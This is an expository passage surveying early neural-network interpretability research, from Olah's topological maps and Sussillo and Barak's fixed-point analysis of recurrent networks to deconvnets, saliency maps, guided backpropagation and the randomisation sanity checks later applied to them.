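*Visualizing Representations* (January 2015) applied these methods to the hidden layers of networks. One network, with a hidden layer of 100 sigmoid units, had learned to classify the digits. Olah drew each image joined to its nearest neighbours, first using the pixels and then using the hidden layer's activations. The classes were tangled in the first drawing and much better separated in the second. One would expect this from the small networks, but the drawings do not show which units or weights separated the classes.

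Olah's map of a translation network was more surprising because it grouped sentences mainly by their first word. The system used one recurrent network to read an English sentence and another to write it in French. Olah used t-SNE to map the internal state at the end of the English sentence, which has to contain everything the second network needs. He suggested that the network might have been emphasising what it needed for the first French word, which it was about to produce, or that the first word might simply be the hardest to translate. It was unclear from the map which explanation was right. A map of the state one word later would have been a useful check, since the grouping should change if the network emphasises whatever it needs next.

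Olah also wanted to compare networks. Two networks can do the same thing with their units in a different order, so comparing them unit by unit is misleading. Reordering the units keeps the distances between inputs in a network's representation the same. In the two-pixel network, the original and swapped pairs were at (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9), which are 1.27 apart, and exchanging the two units doesn't change that distance. Olah listed all the distances between digits in each network's representation and ran t-SNE on the lists, which produced a map where each point represented a whole network. He suggested using the map to check whether networks with similar accuracy work in similar ways internally.

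### Counting pieces and holes

Olah's 2014 essay inspired a more systematic test. *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) measured how the shape of a class changes from layer to layer, using Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A disc has one piece and no loops, while a ring has one piece and one loop.

They made three artificial data sets with known shapes. In one, nine discs filled nine holes in a larger disc, and another contained nine pairs of linked thick rings. They trained at least 30 networks of each design until these made no errors on the training points and almost none on new ones. They then estimated the Betti numbers after every layer. Both classes nearly always ended up as a single piece without loops or hollows. The change was fastest with rectifiers and slowest with tanh. The linked rings took the most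 layers to simplify.

According to Olah's theorem, tanh should not simplify anything in the hidden layers as long as the weights keep different points apart. Naitzat and his co-authors attribute the change to rounding, because a computer stores any value of tanh close enough to 1 as exactly 1, which merges points. Their method of measurement may also have contributed. They used links between near neighbours in a finite sample to judge whether points belonged to the same piece, so they could have counted two pieces as one if a layer squeezed them close together.

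Their results for real data depend heavily on the scale of measurement. A larger scale joins points that are further apart. They trained networks with ten layers to distinguish handwritten zeros from other digits, after reducing the images to 50 dimensions. The table gives the sum of the Betti numbers for the zeros.

| Scale | Input | tanh, layer 5 | tanh, layer 10 | Rectifier, layer 5 | Rectifier, layer 10 |
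|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 525 | 145 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The zeros simplified dramatically at the finest scale, but at the coarsest they were already a single piece at the input, so there was nothing to simplify. This dependence on scale was not a problem for the artificial data, because Naitzat and colleagues knew the true shapes and could choose a scale that recovered them. They thought working out the shape of the set of all cat images would remain impossible for the foreseeable future.

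### Olah's verdict in 2025

In May 2025 Olah commented on a Hacker News thread about *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an article based on his 2014 essay. He said he had found the topological view useful in places, but after a decade of trying to understand networks, "I just haven't gotten that much traction out of it". He had found much more success treating features as directions and studying circuits.

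One likely reason is that topology discards details that people investigating a network usually need. A driving network that follows the grass and one that follows the lane markings might both gather the images that call for a left turn into a single connected piece. Their Betti numbers would then be the same, although only the network that follows lane markings can cross a bridge, where there is no grass.

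Others have kept looking for useful shapes inside networks. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that topological methods revealed some of what the layers of convolutional networks do, but little when applied directly to the weights or activations of language models. The methods were more useful after another method had split the activations into separate features. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes language models that represent days of the week and months of the year in arrangements that reflect the relationships between them. These studies look at the shape of a few related concepts, a much smaller object than the set of all cat images.

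## Recurrent networks explained by their stable states

Olah's drawings follow a set of inputs from layer to layer. A recurrent network also has an internal state that keeps changing, even when the weights and the input stay the same. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2013) tracked these changes in trained networks of 100 to 1,000 units and used them to work out the procedure each network followed to do its task. Their work is an early example of the most demanding kind of understanding, which goes beyond finding what the units respond to.

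### One unit that stores one bit

A fixed point is a state that does not change while the input stays constant. The recurrent unit described earlier, whose activation halves at every step after an input, has one fixed point, at 0.

A unit with stronger feedback can store information permanently. Suppose its total, x, changes at the rate −x + 2 tanh(x). The −x term pulls the total towards 0, and the 2 tanh(x) term is the unit's own output, fed back with a weight of 2. The two terms cancel at the fixed points −1.915, 0 and 1.915. The rate is −0.07 at 2 and +0.09 at 1.8, so a total near 1.915 moves towards 1.915. This makes 1.915 a stable fixed point, or attractor, as is −1.915. The fixed point at 0 is unstable, because a total of 0.1 rises and a total of −0.1 falls.

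This unit stores one bit, positive or negative, because its total settles at one of two stable points, 1.915 or −1.915. To change the bit from positive to negative, an input has to push the total past the unstable point at 0. An input that lowers the total's rate of change by 1 for 2 units of time brings the total down from 1.915 to about 0.7, and the total then returns to 1.915. If the same input lasts for 4 units of time, the total passes 0 and later settles at −1.915.

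### Searching for states that barely move

In a network with N units, the state is a point in N dimensions. Each unit's total drifts back towards 0, as in the example, while the inputs and the activations of the other units push it up or down. Sussillo and Barak write F(x) for the list of N rates of change at state x. A fixed point is any state where F(x) is zero.

In a network with more than one unit, a fixed point can be stable in some directions and unstable in others. Such a point is called a saddle point, and it is like a mountain pass. A ball rolling down the ridge towards the pass could come to rest there, but a slight nudge sideways sends it into one valley or the other. Sussillo and Barak give an example with two variables, a and b, that change at the rates (1 − a²)b and a/2 − b. It has attractors at (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and a saddle point at (0, 0).

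Running a simulation finds attractors, where the state ends up, and running it backwards finds points that are unstable in every direction. Neither finds saddles, so Sussillo and Barak searched for them with the function q(x) = ½|F(x)|², which is half the squared speed of the state. It is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else. The search starts from a state that the network has visited and changes it in small steps that reduce q, much as activation maximisation changes an image. Each search finds only one point, so they repeated it from many starting states.

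Some searches end where q is very small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak call these points slow points, and they include them in their analysis because few realistic tasks need a memory that lasts forever. If the state takes an hour to drift away and the task takes a minute, the difference from a true fixed point hardly matters.

The next step is to linearise around each point. Close to a fixed point, the rates of change are almost proportional to the displacement from it, so the movement splits into independent components, each of which grows, shrinks or rotates at its own rate. These components come from the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how each unit's rate of change depends on the state of every unit. At the saddle in the two-variable example, a small displacement along (1, 0.37) becomes 1.44 times as large in one unit of time, and one along (1, −1.37) shrinks to about a quarter. Nearby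 states therefore approach the saddle along one line and leave along the other, towards one of the two attractors. Around a slow point, the approximation works only for displacements large enough to outweigh the remaining drift and small enough for the curvature not to matter.

### Three bits in a thousand units

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits. Its three inputs were usually 0, but at random times one carried a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each of the three outputs had to show the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two. The network therefore had to hold any of eight patterns, from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, 1, 1). The outputs also fed back into the network. Training changed only the weights that produced the outputs and left the other connections random.

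They then ran the network through all the transitions between patterns and picked 600 of the states it passed through. Searching from these states with the input switched off, they found 26 distinct fixed points.

| Fixed points | Unstable directions | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | Each holds one of the eight patterns |
| 16 | 1 | They carry transitions between patterns |
| 2 | 4 | No obvious use |

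Between pulses, the state rests at one of the eight attractors. A pulse pushes it away in a direction specific to that input. Each of the 16 saddles has 999 stable directions and one unstable direction. States from a large region converge on the saddle along the stable directions, then leave along the unstable one toward an attractor on one side or the other. A full pulse pushes the state past the boundary on which the saddle lies, and the state then settles at a new attractor.

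Eight patterns form 12 pairs that differ in one bit, so 16 saddles are more than the task needs. Sussillo and Barak confirm that there can be more than one saddle between two attractors. They point out that networks people design to store eight patterns do not have these redundant saddles.

Sussillo and Barak ran two checks on whether the saddles played a part in the transitions. First, they placed the state just off a saddle in its unstable direction, and it moved to the attractors. This is an intervention inside the network, the kind of test Barez and colleagues ask for. Second, for the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), they raised the size of the pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to the saddle, until it crossed over and settled in the new pattern. The task used only pulses of +1 or −1, so the explanation also covered inputs outside the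 task. Sussillo and Barak reported the second check for only one of the 24 possible transitions.

### Oscillations and running averages

Fixed points seemed less likely to explain a 200-unit network that produced sine waves, because its state circled continuously and stayed far from any fixed point. The network received one of 51 constant inputs, each specifying a different frequency. The slowest wave took about 63 seconds per cycle and the fastest about 10.

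Sussillo and Barak held the input constant and found a fixed point with two unstable directions in the middle of each loop. The linear approximation around that point describes a state that spirals outwards and gives its speed of rotation. For all 51 inputs, this speed closely matched the frequency the network had learned to produce. This match is good evidence because the network never visits these fixed points, so the approximation there could easily have given the wrong frequencies.

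A third network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses. Each pulse could have any value between −1 and 1. After pulses of 0.6 and −0.2, the correct output is 0.2. If the next pulse is 0.4, the output should become 0.1. The network can't calculate this from its previous output alone, so it has to store the last two pulses.

A designer might build a flat sheet of fixed points, one for each pair of numbers. Training produced a two-dimensional sheet of slow points that approximated this design but contained only two fixed points. Sussillo and Barak tested how much of the computation this sheet explained by replacing the network with linear approximations around 2,000 slow points, using the one for the nearest point at each moment.

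After a new pulse, the patchwork closely matched how the real network stored the new value, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but only roughly matched how it moved the previous value into the place of the older one, with an error of 0.074. For comparison, always guessing 0 for a number drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 gives an error of 0.333.

All of these tasks were deliberately simple, and Sussillo and Barak left open whether the method would work on more complicated ones. They also knew what each network had to store before they looked for it, and eight attractors are easy to interpret when the task has eight patterns. They described each network's states but did not explain how the weights determine where the fixed points are.

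### Cells that follow quotation marks

Networks trained on ordinary text must keep track of far more, and nobody has a full list of it beforehand. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux operating system. They mainly studied LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a kind of recurrent network with special memory cells.

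At each character, a cell's new value is f times its old value plus i times g, where g is a proposed change between −1 and 1. The gates f and i, both between 0 and 1, set how much of the old value the cell keeps and how much of the change it adds. All three depend on the current input and the network's previous state. A cell could record whether the text is inside quotation marks by keeping f near 1 and i near 0 on ordinary letters and changing its value at each quotation mark. But f must be very close to 1. If f is 0.98, less than 1 per cent of the value remains after 230 characters, compared with 79 per cent if f is 0.999.

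Such a cell is easy to set up by hand, but nobody had shown that training on real text would produce one. Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character of a text by the value of a single cell, from red for −1 to blue for +1, and found several cells with a clear pattern. One cell's value started high on each line and fell until the line ended, so it acted as a line-length counter. Others switched on inside quotation marks, code comments, or the brackets after an "if". Another grew stronger with deeper indentation in the code.

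The quotation cell kept track of passages of about 230 characters, although training passed errors back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones.

Their paper does not give the share of cells that they could interpret. Karpathy estimated it at about 5 per cent, or about 26 cells in a layer of 512. He could not interpret a large portion of the others. Those cells may still matter, because they could carry information jointly or respond to several unrelated things. Colouring the text by one cell at a time is a poor way to discover either.

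Karpathy and colleagues also did not switch off any of the readable cells to see whether predictions got worse. Their evidence that the network used this kind of information came from comparing the LSTM's predictions with those of a statistical model that could use only the last 20 characters. Lines in *War and Peace* were about 70 characters long, and the LSTM was much better at predicting where they ended. For closing braces in the Linux code, it had only a slight advantage when the opening brace was within 20 characters. The advantage grew until the distance reached about 60 characters, then slowly declined. The network must therefore have tracked line length and open braces, but not necessarily with the cells in the pictures.

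An analysis of errors showed that the LSTM had not learned to go back to what it had just read and copy it. If it could not predict the letters of the name "Mary" the first time, it almost always made the same mistakes when the name appeared again, even within the same sentence. Looking for readable cells would probably not have revealed this failure, because there was no copying cell to find.

Like one bit of Sussillo and Barak's memory network, the quotation cell holds a value until a particular input changes it. But Karpathy and colleagues did not work out which weights opened and closed its gates, or which later predictions depended on it. A year later, *LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for exploring the states of such networks, still described it as unclear whether the networks discovered phrases, grammar or topics.

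### Fixed-point analysis since 2013

Neuroscientists adopted the method widely. They can train an artificial network on a task that an animal performs and use the network's fixed points to suggest how the brain might do it. In 2018 Matthew Golub and Sussillo released a software toolkit for finding fixed points. *JEDI* (2026) used a modified version to check a model that infers dynamics from neural activity. The paper compared the inferred fixed points with those of an artificial network whose equations were known, and also applied the search to recordings from the motor cortex.

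Sussillo and Barak's explanations may apply to more than the particular networks they trained. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), an overview of research on neural computation, reports that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but share the same arrangement of fixed points. If so, working out one network's procedure also teaches us something about the others. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* describes how networks trained on many tasks reuse the same patterns of movement for different tasks.

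*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) is more critical, objecting that researchers choose subjectively how slow a slow point must be. The criteria do vary. *JEDI* used a cut-off of 10^−15 for the artificial network and 10^−9 for the motor cortex, while *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepted points with q below 10^−10. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) kept the slowest 100 of about 1,000 candidates for part of its analysis. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the networks differ in scale. Sussillo and Barak had already compromised between a strict cut-off, which gave their patchwork better approximations, and a loose one, which covered more of the sheet.

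Another part of the 2025 criticism is that linear approximations are not valid around slow points, and that even around a true fixed point they cannot describe a region with several fixed points or the transitions between them. These transitions are half of what the three-bit network does. Sussillo and Barak studied them by simulating the full network between one point and the next, which shows the path but does not provide a simple equation for it. The proposed alternative is to fit a low-dimensional model to data from the network, with the aim of covering all the relevant activity at once.

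Changing inputs also make the analysis harder, because a new input can move or remove the fixed points. Sussillo and Barak avoided this by searching for fixed points with the input off or constant, but in a text the input changes with every word or character. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) found stable points and saddles in recurrent networks that sort sentences into seven classes of request. It also held the input constant during the search and treated the effect of a changing input as a separate step.

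*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) tracked a moving fixed point in the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates its state repeatedly while processing one picture. Each update had a single attracting fixed point, in a slightly different place from the last, and the network's state trailed it by one update. An untrained version also had attracting fixed points, so the attraction came from the network's design rather than from training. Any explanation of what the network learned therefore has to come from where the fixed points move.

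## Tracing a response back to the pixels

Colouring a text by the value of one cell shows which characters activate it. This is harder with photographs, because a unit in a high layer of an image network responds to a large patch, and the patch alone doesn't show which part of it caused the response. Drawing the weights, as Pomerleau did, works only for units that take pixels directly as input.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (November 2013), Zeiler and Fergus described a method for visualizing the higher layers. Their motive was partly practical. Nobody knew why AlexNet worked so well, so researchers had to improve on it by trial and error.

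### Running the network backwards

Their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, uses the trained filters in reverse order and needs no training of its own. The procedure is:

1. Show the network an image and calculate all the activations. At each pooling step, record where the largest value in each neighbourhood was.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back at its recorded position, with zeros around it.
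4. Apply the rectifier, which turns negative values into zero.
5. Apply the transposed filters: multiply each value by the weights of its filter, and add the products to the positions that the filter originally read.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, leaving out step 3 where there was no pooling, until the result is an image.

Unit A, which detects a left pixel brighter than the right one, turned the row 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 into the map 0, 0, 0, 0.9. Suppose a pooling step then keeps the larger value of each pair, which leaves 0 and 0.9, and records that the 0.9 came from the second place in its pair. On the way back, the 0.9 returns to the fourth position and the rectifier leaves it unchanged. The transposed filter multiplies it by 2 and −2, which gives 1.8 at the fourth pixel, −1.8 at the fifth and 0 everywhere else. The result is a bright pixel next to a dark one, where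 the brightness drops in the original row. Without the recorded position, the edge could have been one pixel further left.

The recorded positions, which Zeiler and Fergus called switches, come from one image. The result therefore resembles a piece of that image, with the parts that contributed most to the activation standing out, and does not show everything the unit responds to.

### What appeared at each layer

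Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected feature maps from layers 2 to 5 of a network modelled on AlexNet. To get a broader view of each feature, they searched the validation images, which the network had not trained on, for the map's nine strongest activations. They printed the nine reconstructions beside the image patches that had caused them.

| Layer | What the strongest responses had in common |
|---|---|
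| 2 | Corners, and combinations of edges and colours |
| 3 | Textures, such as mesh patterns, and printed text |
| 4 | Parts typical of certain classes, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs |
| 5 | Whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs |

The reconstructions sometimes showed what a map responded to when the patches alone did not make it clear. The nine patches for one map in layer 5 showed different objects and seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed only the grass in the background.

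Choosing the maps at random prevented Zeiler and Fergus from printing only the ones that were easiest to read. But nine patches out of 50,000 images are extreme cases. A map that responds most strongly to dogs' faces may respond a little less strongly to something quite different, and these pictures would not show it. The descriptions in the table are also judgements made by eye.

The same pictures, made at intervals during training, showed that features in the lower layers settled after a few passes through the training images, while those in the upper layers took 40 to 50. This was a reason not to stop training early.

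### Repairing AlexNet's first layers

Zeiler and Fergus found a fault in each of AlexNet's first two layers. Most first-layer filters responded to either very fine or very coarse patterns, with few in between. The second layer contained aliasing, false patterns that come from sampling an image too sparsely.

They blamed the aliasing on the stride, the number of pixels a filter moves between positions. AlexNet's first layer had a stride of 4. If an image has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a filter applied only at every fourth pixel gets the same sequence of values as it would from stripes that repeat every 20 pixels. A stride of 2 distinguishes the two patterns because it samples the finer stripes two or three times per repeat and the coarser ones ten times.

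Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. In pictures of the new network, the aliasing was gone and fewer filters were "dead". The error rates also fell. The error rates below are percentages for the 2012 validation images, a different set from the one used for the AlexNet error rates given earlier.

| Network | First choice wrong | Correct class not in top five |
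|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's design, retrained by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5 | 18.1 |
| Revised design | 38.4 | 16.5 |
| Revised design with more filters in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5 | 16.0 |

Combining six networks reduced the top-five error on the test images to 14.8 per cent, the best published result at the time.

This is a rare case from the period of someone looking inside a network, finding a fault and building a better network. But the whole improvement of 1.6 percentage points in the top-five error cannot be attributed to the pictures, because the revised network also restored many connections between the middle layers. AlexNet lacked these because it ran on two graphics cards. Zeiler and Fergus did not test the changes separately. They gained another half a point by adding filters to the middle layers, which no picture had suggested, so trial and error was still useful, even though the pictures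 had helped guide it.

### Covering part of the image

Zeiler and Fergus also wanted to know whether the network recognised the object itself or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded, for each position, how the network's output changed.

Their paper shows three photographs. In the first, a Pomeranian has a ball. The network answered "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible, the answer became "tennis ball". In the second, the strongest feature map in layer 5 responded to lettering on the side of a car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. In the third, the strongest map responded to people's faces, but the correct class depended on a dog. The last two cases show that pointing to the most active feature can be a poor way to explain a decision, because that feature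 may have little to do with it.

The grey square also provided a check on the reconstructions. When it covered the area that a reconstruction had highlighted, activity in the corresponding feature map dropped sharply. This is better evidence than the reconstruction alone, because it comes from changing the input and observing the effect.

In a variation of the test, Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, hid the same part of each face, such as the left eye, and checked whether a layer's representation changed in a similar way for all five. Lower scores mean more consistent changes. In layer 5 the scores were 0.067 and 0.069 for the eyes and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly chosen areas. So layer 5 seemed to represent eyes similarly across different dogs, although nobody had labelled the eyes. In layer 7 the difference between facial features and random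 areas had almost disappeared.

The result of covering a pixel depends on the value that replaces it. In the two-pixel network, unit C gives 0.9 for the pair 0.9 and 0.2. Replacing the right pixel with mid-grey, 0.5, lowers this to 0.3. Replacing it with black, 0, raises it to 1.3, because the contrast increases. The right pixel therefore seems to have raised the output in the first test and lowered it in the second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of such methods, lists covering among those that can give implausible explanations because the altered images are unlike real ones. Covering is also slow, since moving a square to 20 by 20 positions means running the network 400 times.

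### The saliency map

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, December 2013) described how to compute a saliency map for one class in one photograph with a single backward pass. The paper also described how to generate artificial images of whole classes.

Their reasoning starts with a linear classifier, whose score for class c is a weighted sum of the pixels, S_c(I) = w·I + b. The size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it for images close to a given photograph I₀. The weights of this approximation are the gradient of the score with respect to the image, w = ∂S_c/∂I, calculated at I₀.

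A colour image has three of these values for each pixel, one per colour channel. The saliency of the pixel in row i and column j is the largest of them, ignoring the sign:

M(i, j) = max over k of |w(i, j, k)|

where k stands for red, green or blue. If the three values at a pixel are 0.3, −0.8 and 0.1, its saliency is 0.8. The map therefore shows where a small change would affect the score most, but not whether the change would raise or lower it. For the two-pixel network, the map is 2 and 2 for both the original and the swapped pair, although the gradients have opposite signs.

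Simonyan and colleagues expected the salient pixels to lie on the object and tested this in a public competition for locating objects. They treated the most salient 5 per cent of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30 per cent as samples of the background. A standard program then divided the image by colour, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4 per cent of the test images. The competition's winner failed on 29.9 per cent, but it had learned from images with the objects' locations marked, while the saliency method had only class labels. The group's own entry from the year before, which had also learned from marked locations, failed on 50.0 per cent.

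This result shows that the gradient can often be used to locate the object, but it is weaker evidence that the map explains the decision. The colour program could find a whole dog from a few salient pixels on its back. And if a network recognised Samoyeds by the snow around them, a correct map would highlight the snow and get a lower score in the competition.

### Three ways back through a rectifier

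Simonyan and colleagues showed that the saliency map and the deconvnet are nearly the same calculation. Both methods pass a signal back through transposed filters and send it to the recorded positions in pooling steps, as backpropagation does, and they differ only at the rectifier.

Backpropagation lets a signal through a unit if the unit was active when the network processed the image, because a small change to an inactive unit's total input doesn't change its output. The deconvnet lets the signal through if the signal itself is positive, whether or not the unit was active.

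Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues at the University of Freiburg combined the two rules in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). Their method, guided backpropagation, lets a signal through only if the unit was active and the signal is positive. The table shows what each method passes on in four cases.

| Unit's total for the image | Signal from the layer above | Saliency map | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
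|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.9 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1.9 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The group needed a new method because their network had no pooling layers, so the deconvnet had no switches to use. For the higher layers, the deconvnet failed to produce recognisable pictures, while guided backpropagation produced sharp ones. To check that the switches made the difference, Springenberg and colleagues added pooling to the trained network. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. On another network, trained with pooling from the start, guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet.

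A cleaner picture may not be more accurate, because deleting negative signals removes the evidence against a class, which the network also uses to decide. For example, an output might subtract unit B from unit A. For the swapped pair, 0.2 and 0.9, only B is active, and it receives a signal of −1. The true gradient is 2 for the left pixel and −2 for the right. Guided backpropagation blocks both units and gives a blank map, which wrongly suggests that neither pixel affects the output.

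### Maps of networks that know nothing

For several years, researchers mostly judged these methods by how convincing the pictures looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and checking whether the map changes, as it should if it shows what the network has learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers, starting at the output and working down in 17 stages until no trained weights remained. At each stage, it compared the new saliency map with the original, both visually and with several measures of similarity. One measure ranked the pixels of each map by value and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

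The plain gradient and Grad-CAM both changed, as they should. Grad-CAM is a later method that works on the last convolutional layer. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heat map. Guided backpropagation hardly changed, and gave much the same picture of the bird even for a network that could not recognise anything.

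Some methods, such as integrated gradients, were harder to judge. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images running from a blank one to the photograph, then multiplies the result by the difference between the photograph and the blank image. After several stages of randomisation, the bird was still visible in its maps, but the signs of the values were scrambled, and agreement between rankings of the signed values fell to zero almost immediately. The bird remained visible because the multiplication copies the image into the map whatever the gradient is.

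In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images. The guided backpropagation map of a handwritten digit still marked most of the digit as relevant. The paper compares such maps to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing routine that uses no network and produces very similar pictures.

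### Why the picture survives

A few months earlier, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) had argued in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet partly reconstruct the input image.

The argument begins with a layer of random filters applied to one patch of an image. A filter is active only if its weighted sum over the patch is positive, so each active filter resembles the patch at least slightly. Averaging many active filters cancels their random differences and leaves the patch. For example, suppose four filters have weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The patch (0.9, 0.2), a bright pixel beside a dark one, activates the first two. Their average is (1, 0), which is already a rough copy of the patch.

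In the true gradient, about half of the active filters receive a positive signal and half a negative one, so their copies of the image patch cancel and leave only noise. Guided backpropagation removes the negative signals, so the copies add up. Doing this for every patch rebuilds the picture, whichever class the signal started from. Convolutional networks are especially prone to this because their filters are small, and a few hundred random filters can cover the possible patterns in a small patch. In one experiment, 70,000 hidden units that each read the whole image produced a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

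Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a reader found an error in the proof of their theorem about guided backpropagation, but their experiments support the main idea. In a small random network, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image of a cat, while the deconvnet and the gradient produced noise. With pooling, the deconvnet produced the cat too. Pooling tends to select active filters, so the switches supply the information about activity that the deconvnet otherwise does not use. This also explains why Springenberg's group found the deconvnet useless without switches.

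Training removes parts of the picture. Filters that have learned to detect edges do not respond to smooth areas, so the background fades. But this filtering is much the same for every class. In one experiment on a trained network, Nie and colleagues chose two random classes for each of 10,000 images and measured how much the maps for the two classes differed. The difference was far larger for the gradient than for the other two methods. They also changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed substantially, while the other two barely changed.

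A guided backpropagation map for the Samoyed could show that details of the face and coat get through the network's filters, but not why "Samoyed" scored higher than "white wolf", because the map for "white wolf" would look almost identical.

The same problem might affect the pictures of single units. Adebayo and colleagues cite a finding by Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi that some of these methods distinguish poorly between units. Zeiler and Fergus's grey-square test partly guards against this, because it checks the connection between a unit and an area of the image without using the deconvnet. However, they published results of that test for only three photographs.

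### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the test depends on the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map highlights it. A random network's map may well do the same, and similar maps therefore do not prove that the method ignores the weights.

They designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, because its maps differed from a random network's and highlighted the right object.

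This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, but it does not contradict Nie and colleagues. A network whose task doesn't involve the baboon can learn filters that discard it, so the baboon disappears from the reconstruction. The panda experiment is more relevant to explaining a particular decision, because it compared different answers from the same network, whereas Yona and Greenfeld compared networks trained for different purposes.

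Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) reported in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that two tests conflicted. They blurred parts of images in the order given by each method's map and measured the effect on the network's output. Guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient on this test, even though the plain gradient had done well on the randomisation test.

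They gave two reasons for the conflict. One is that the randomisation test gives noisy maps better scores. A method that ignored the network and printed new random dots each time would score almost perfectly, because no two of its maps would be alike. Gradient maps are noisy, which improves their scores whether or not the maps are accurate.

The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whether they are trained or random. An accurate map must leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation, so the two maps must be somewhat similar. Residual networks also add a layer's input to its output, so even the class scores stayed similar after Binder and colleagues randomised one layer.

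These are good reasons not to rank methods by their randomisation scores. They are a weaker defence of guided backpropagation against the original criticism, because its maps hardly changed even after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer. Binder and colleagues do not dispute that a good map should depend on what the network has learned.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports that the modified methods are insensitive to the class because of how they change backpropagation, and that methods based on the true gradient do not have this particular fault. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading the maps as pictures of the information the network uses, not as scores of how much each pixel matters. On that reading, the sharp maps have some value, but people have used them for the wrong purpose.

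### Saliency maps in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use saliency maps widely, partly because the maps take little compute to produce. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes gradient and activation maps as useful for quick inspection and debugging, and covers versions for transformers, a newer type of network. It also repeats the 2018 warning that an attractive map may not reflect the network.

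The randomisation test is now routine in such work. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM maps went from sharply focused on the hand to almost uniform when the last layers were randomised.

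Passing the test does not guarantee that a map identifies the pixels that matter. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a network for recognising plant diseases, also randomised the weights, and then removed pixels from 200 test images in the order given by two versions of Grad-CAM. The score summarises the network's confidence as more pixels are removed, so a good map should give a low score. Removing pixels at random reduced confidence more, scoring 0.225 against 0.356 and 0.340 for the maps. The paper attributes this to the leaf filling most of the frame, which leaves plenty of diseased texture after one compact area has gone. The reverse test, which starts without the pixels and restores the highest-ranked ones first, favoured the maps. The paper's explanation is plausible, but the two tests still disagree, and a user has no independent way to choose between them.

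*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, describes this as a general difficulty. The results of removing pixels depend on how many are removed at a time, what replaces them, and whether the score is based on the network's answer or the correct one. The paper also cites earlier experiments. In some, researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels and retrained the network, and several methods did little better than a random ranking. In other experiments, changes to the image that were too small to see altered the map.

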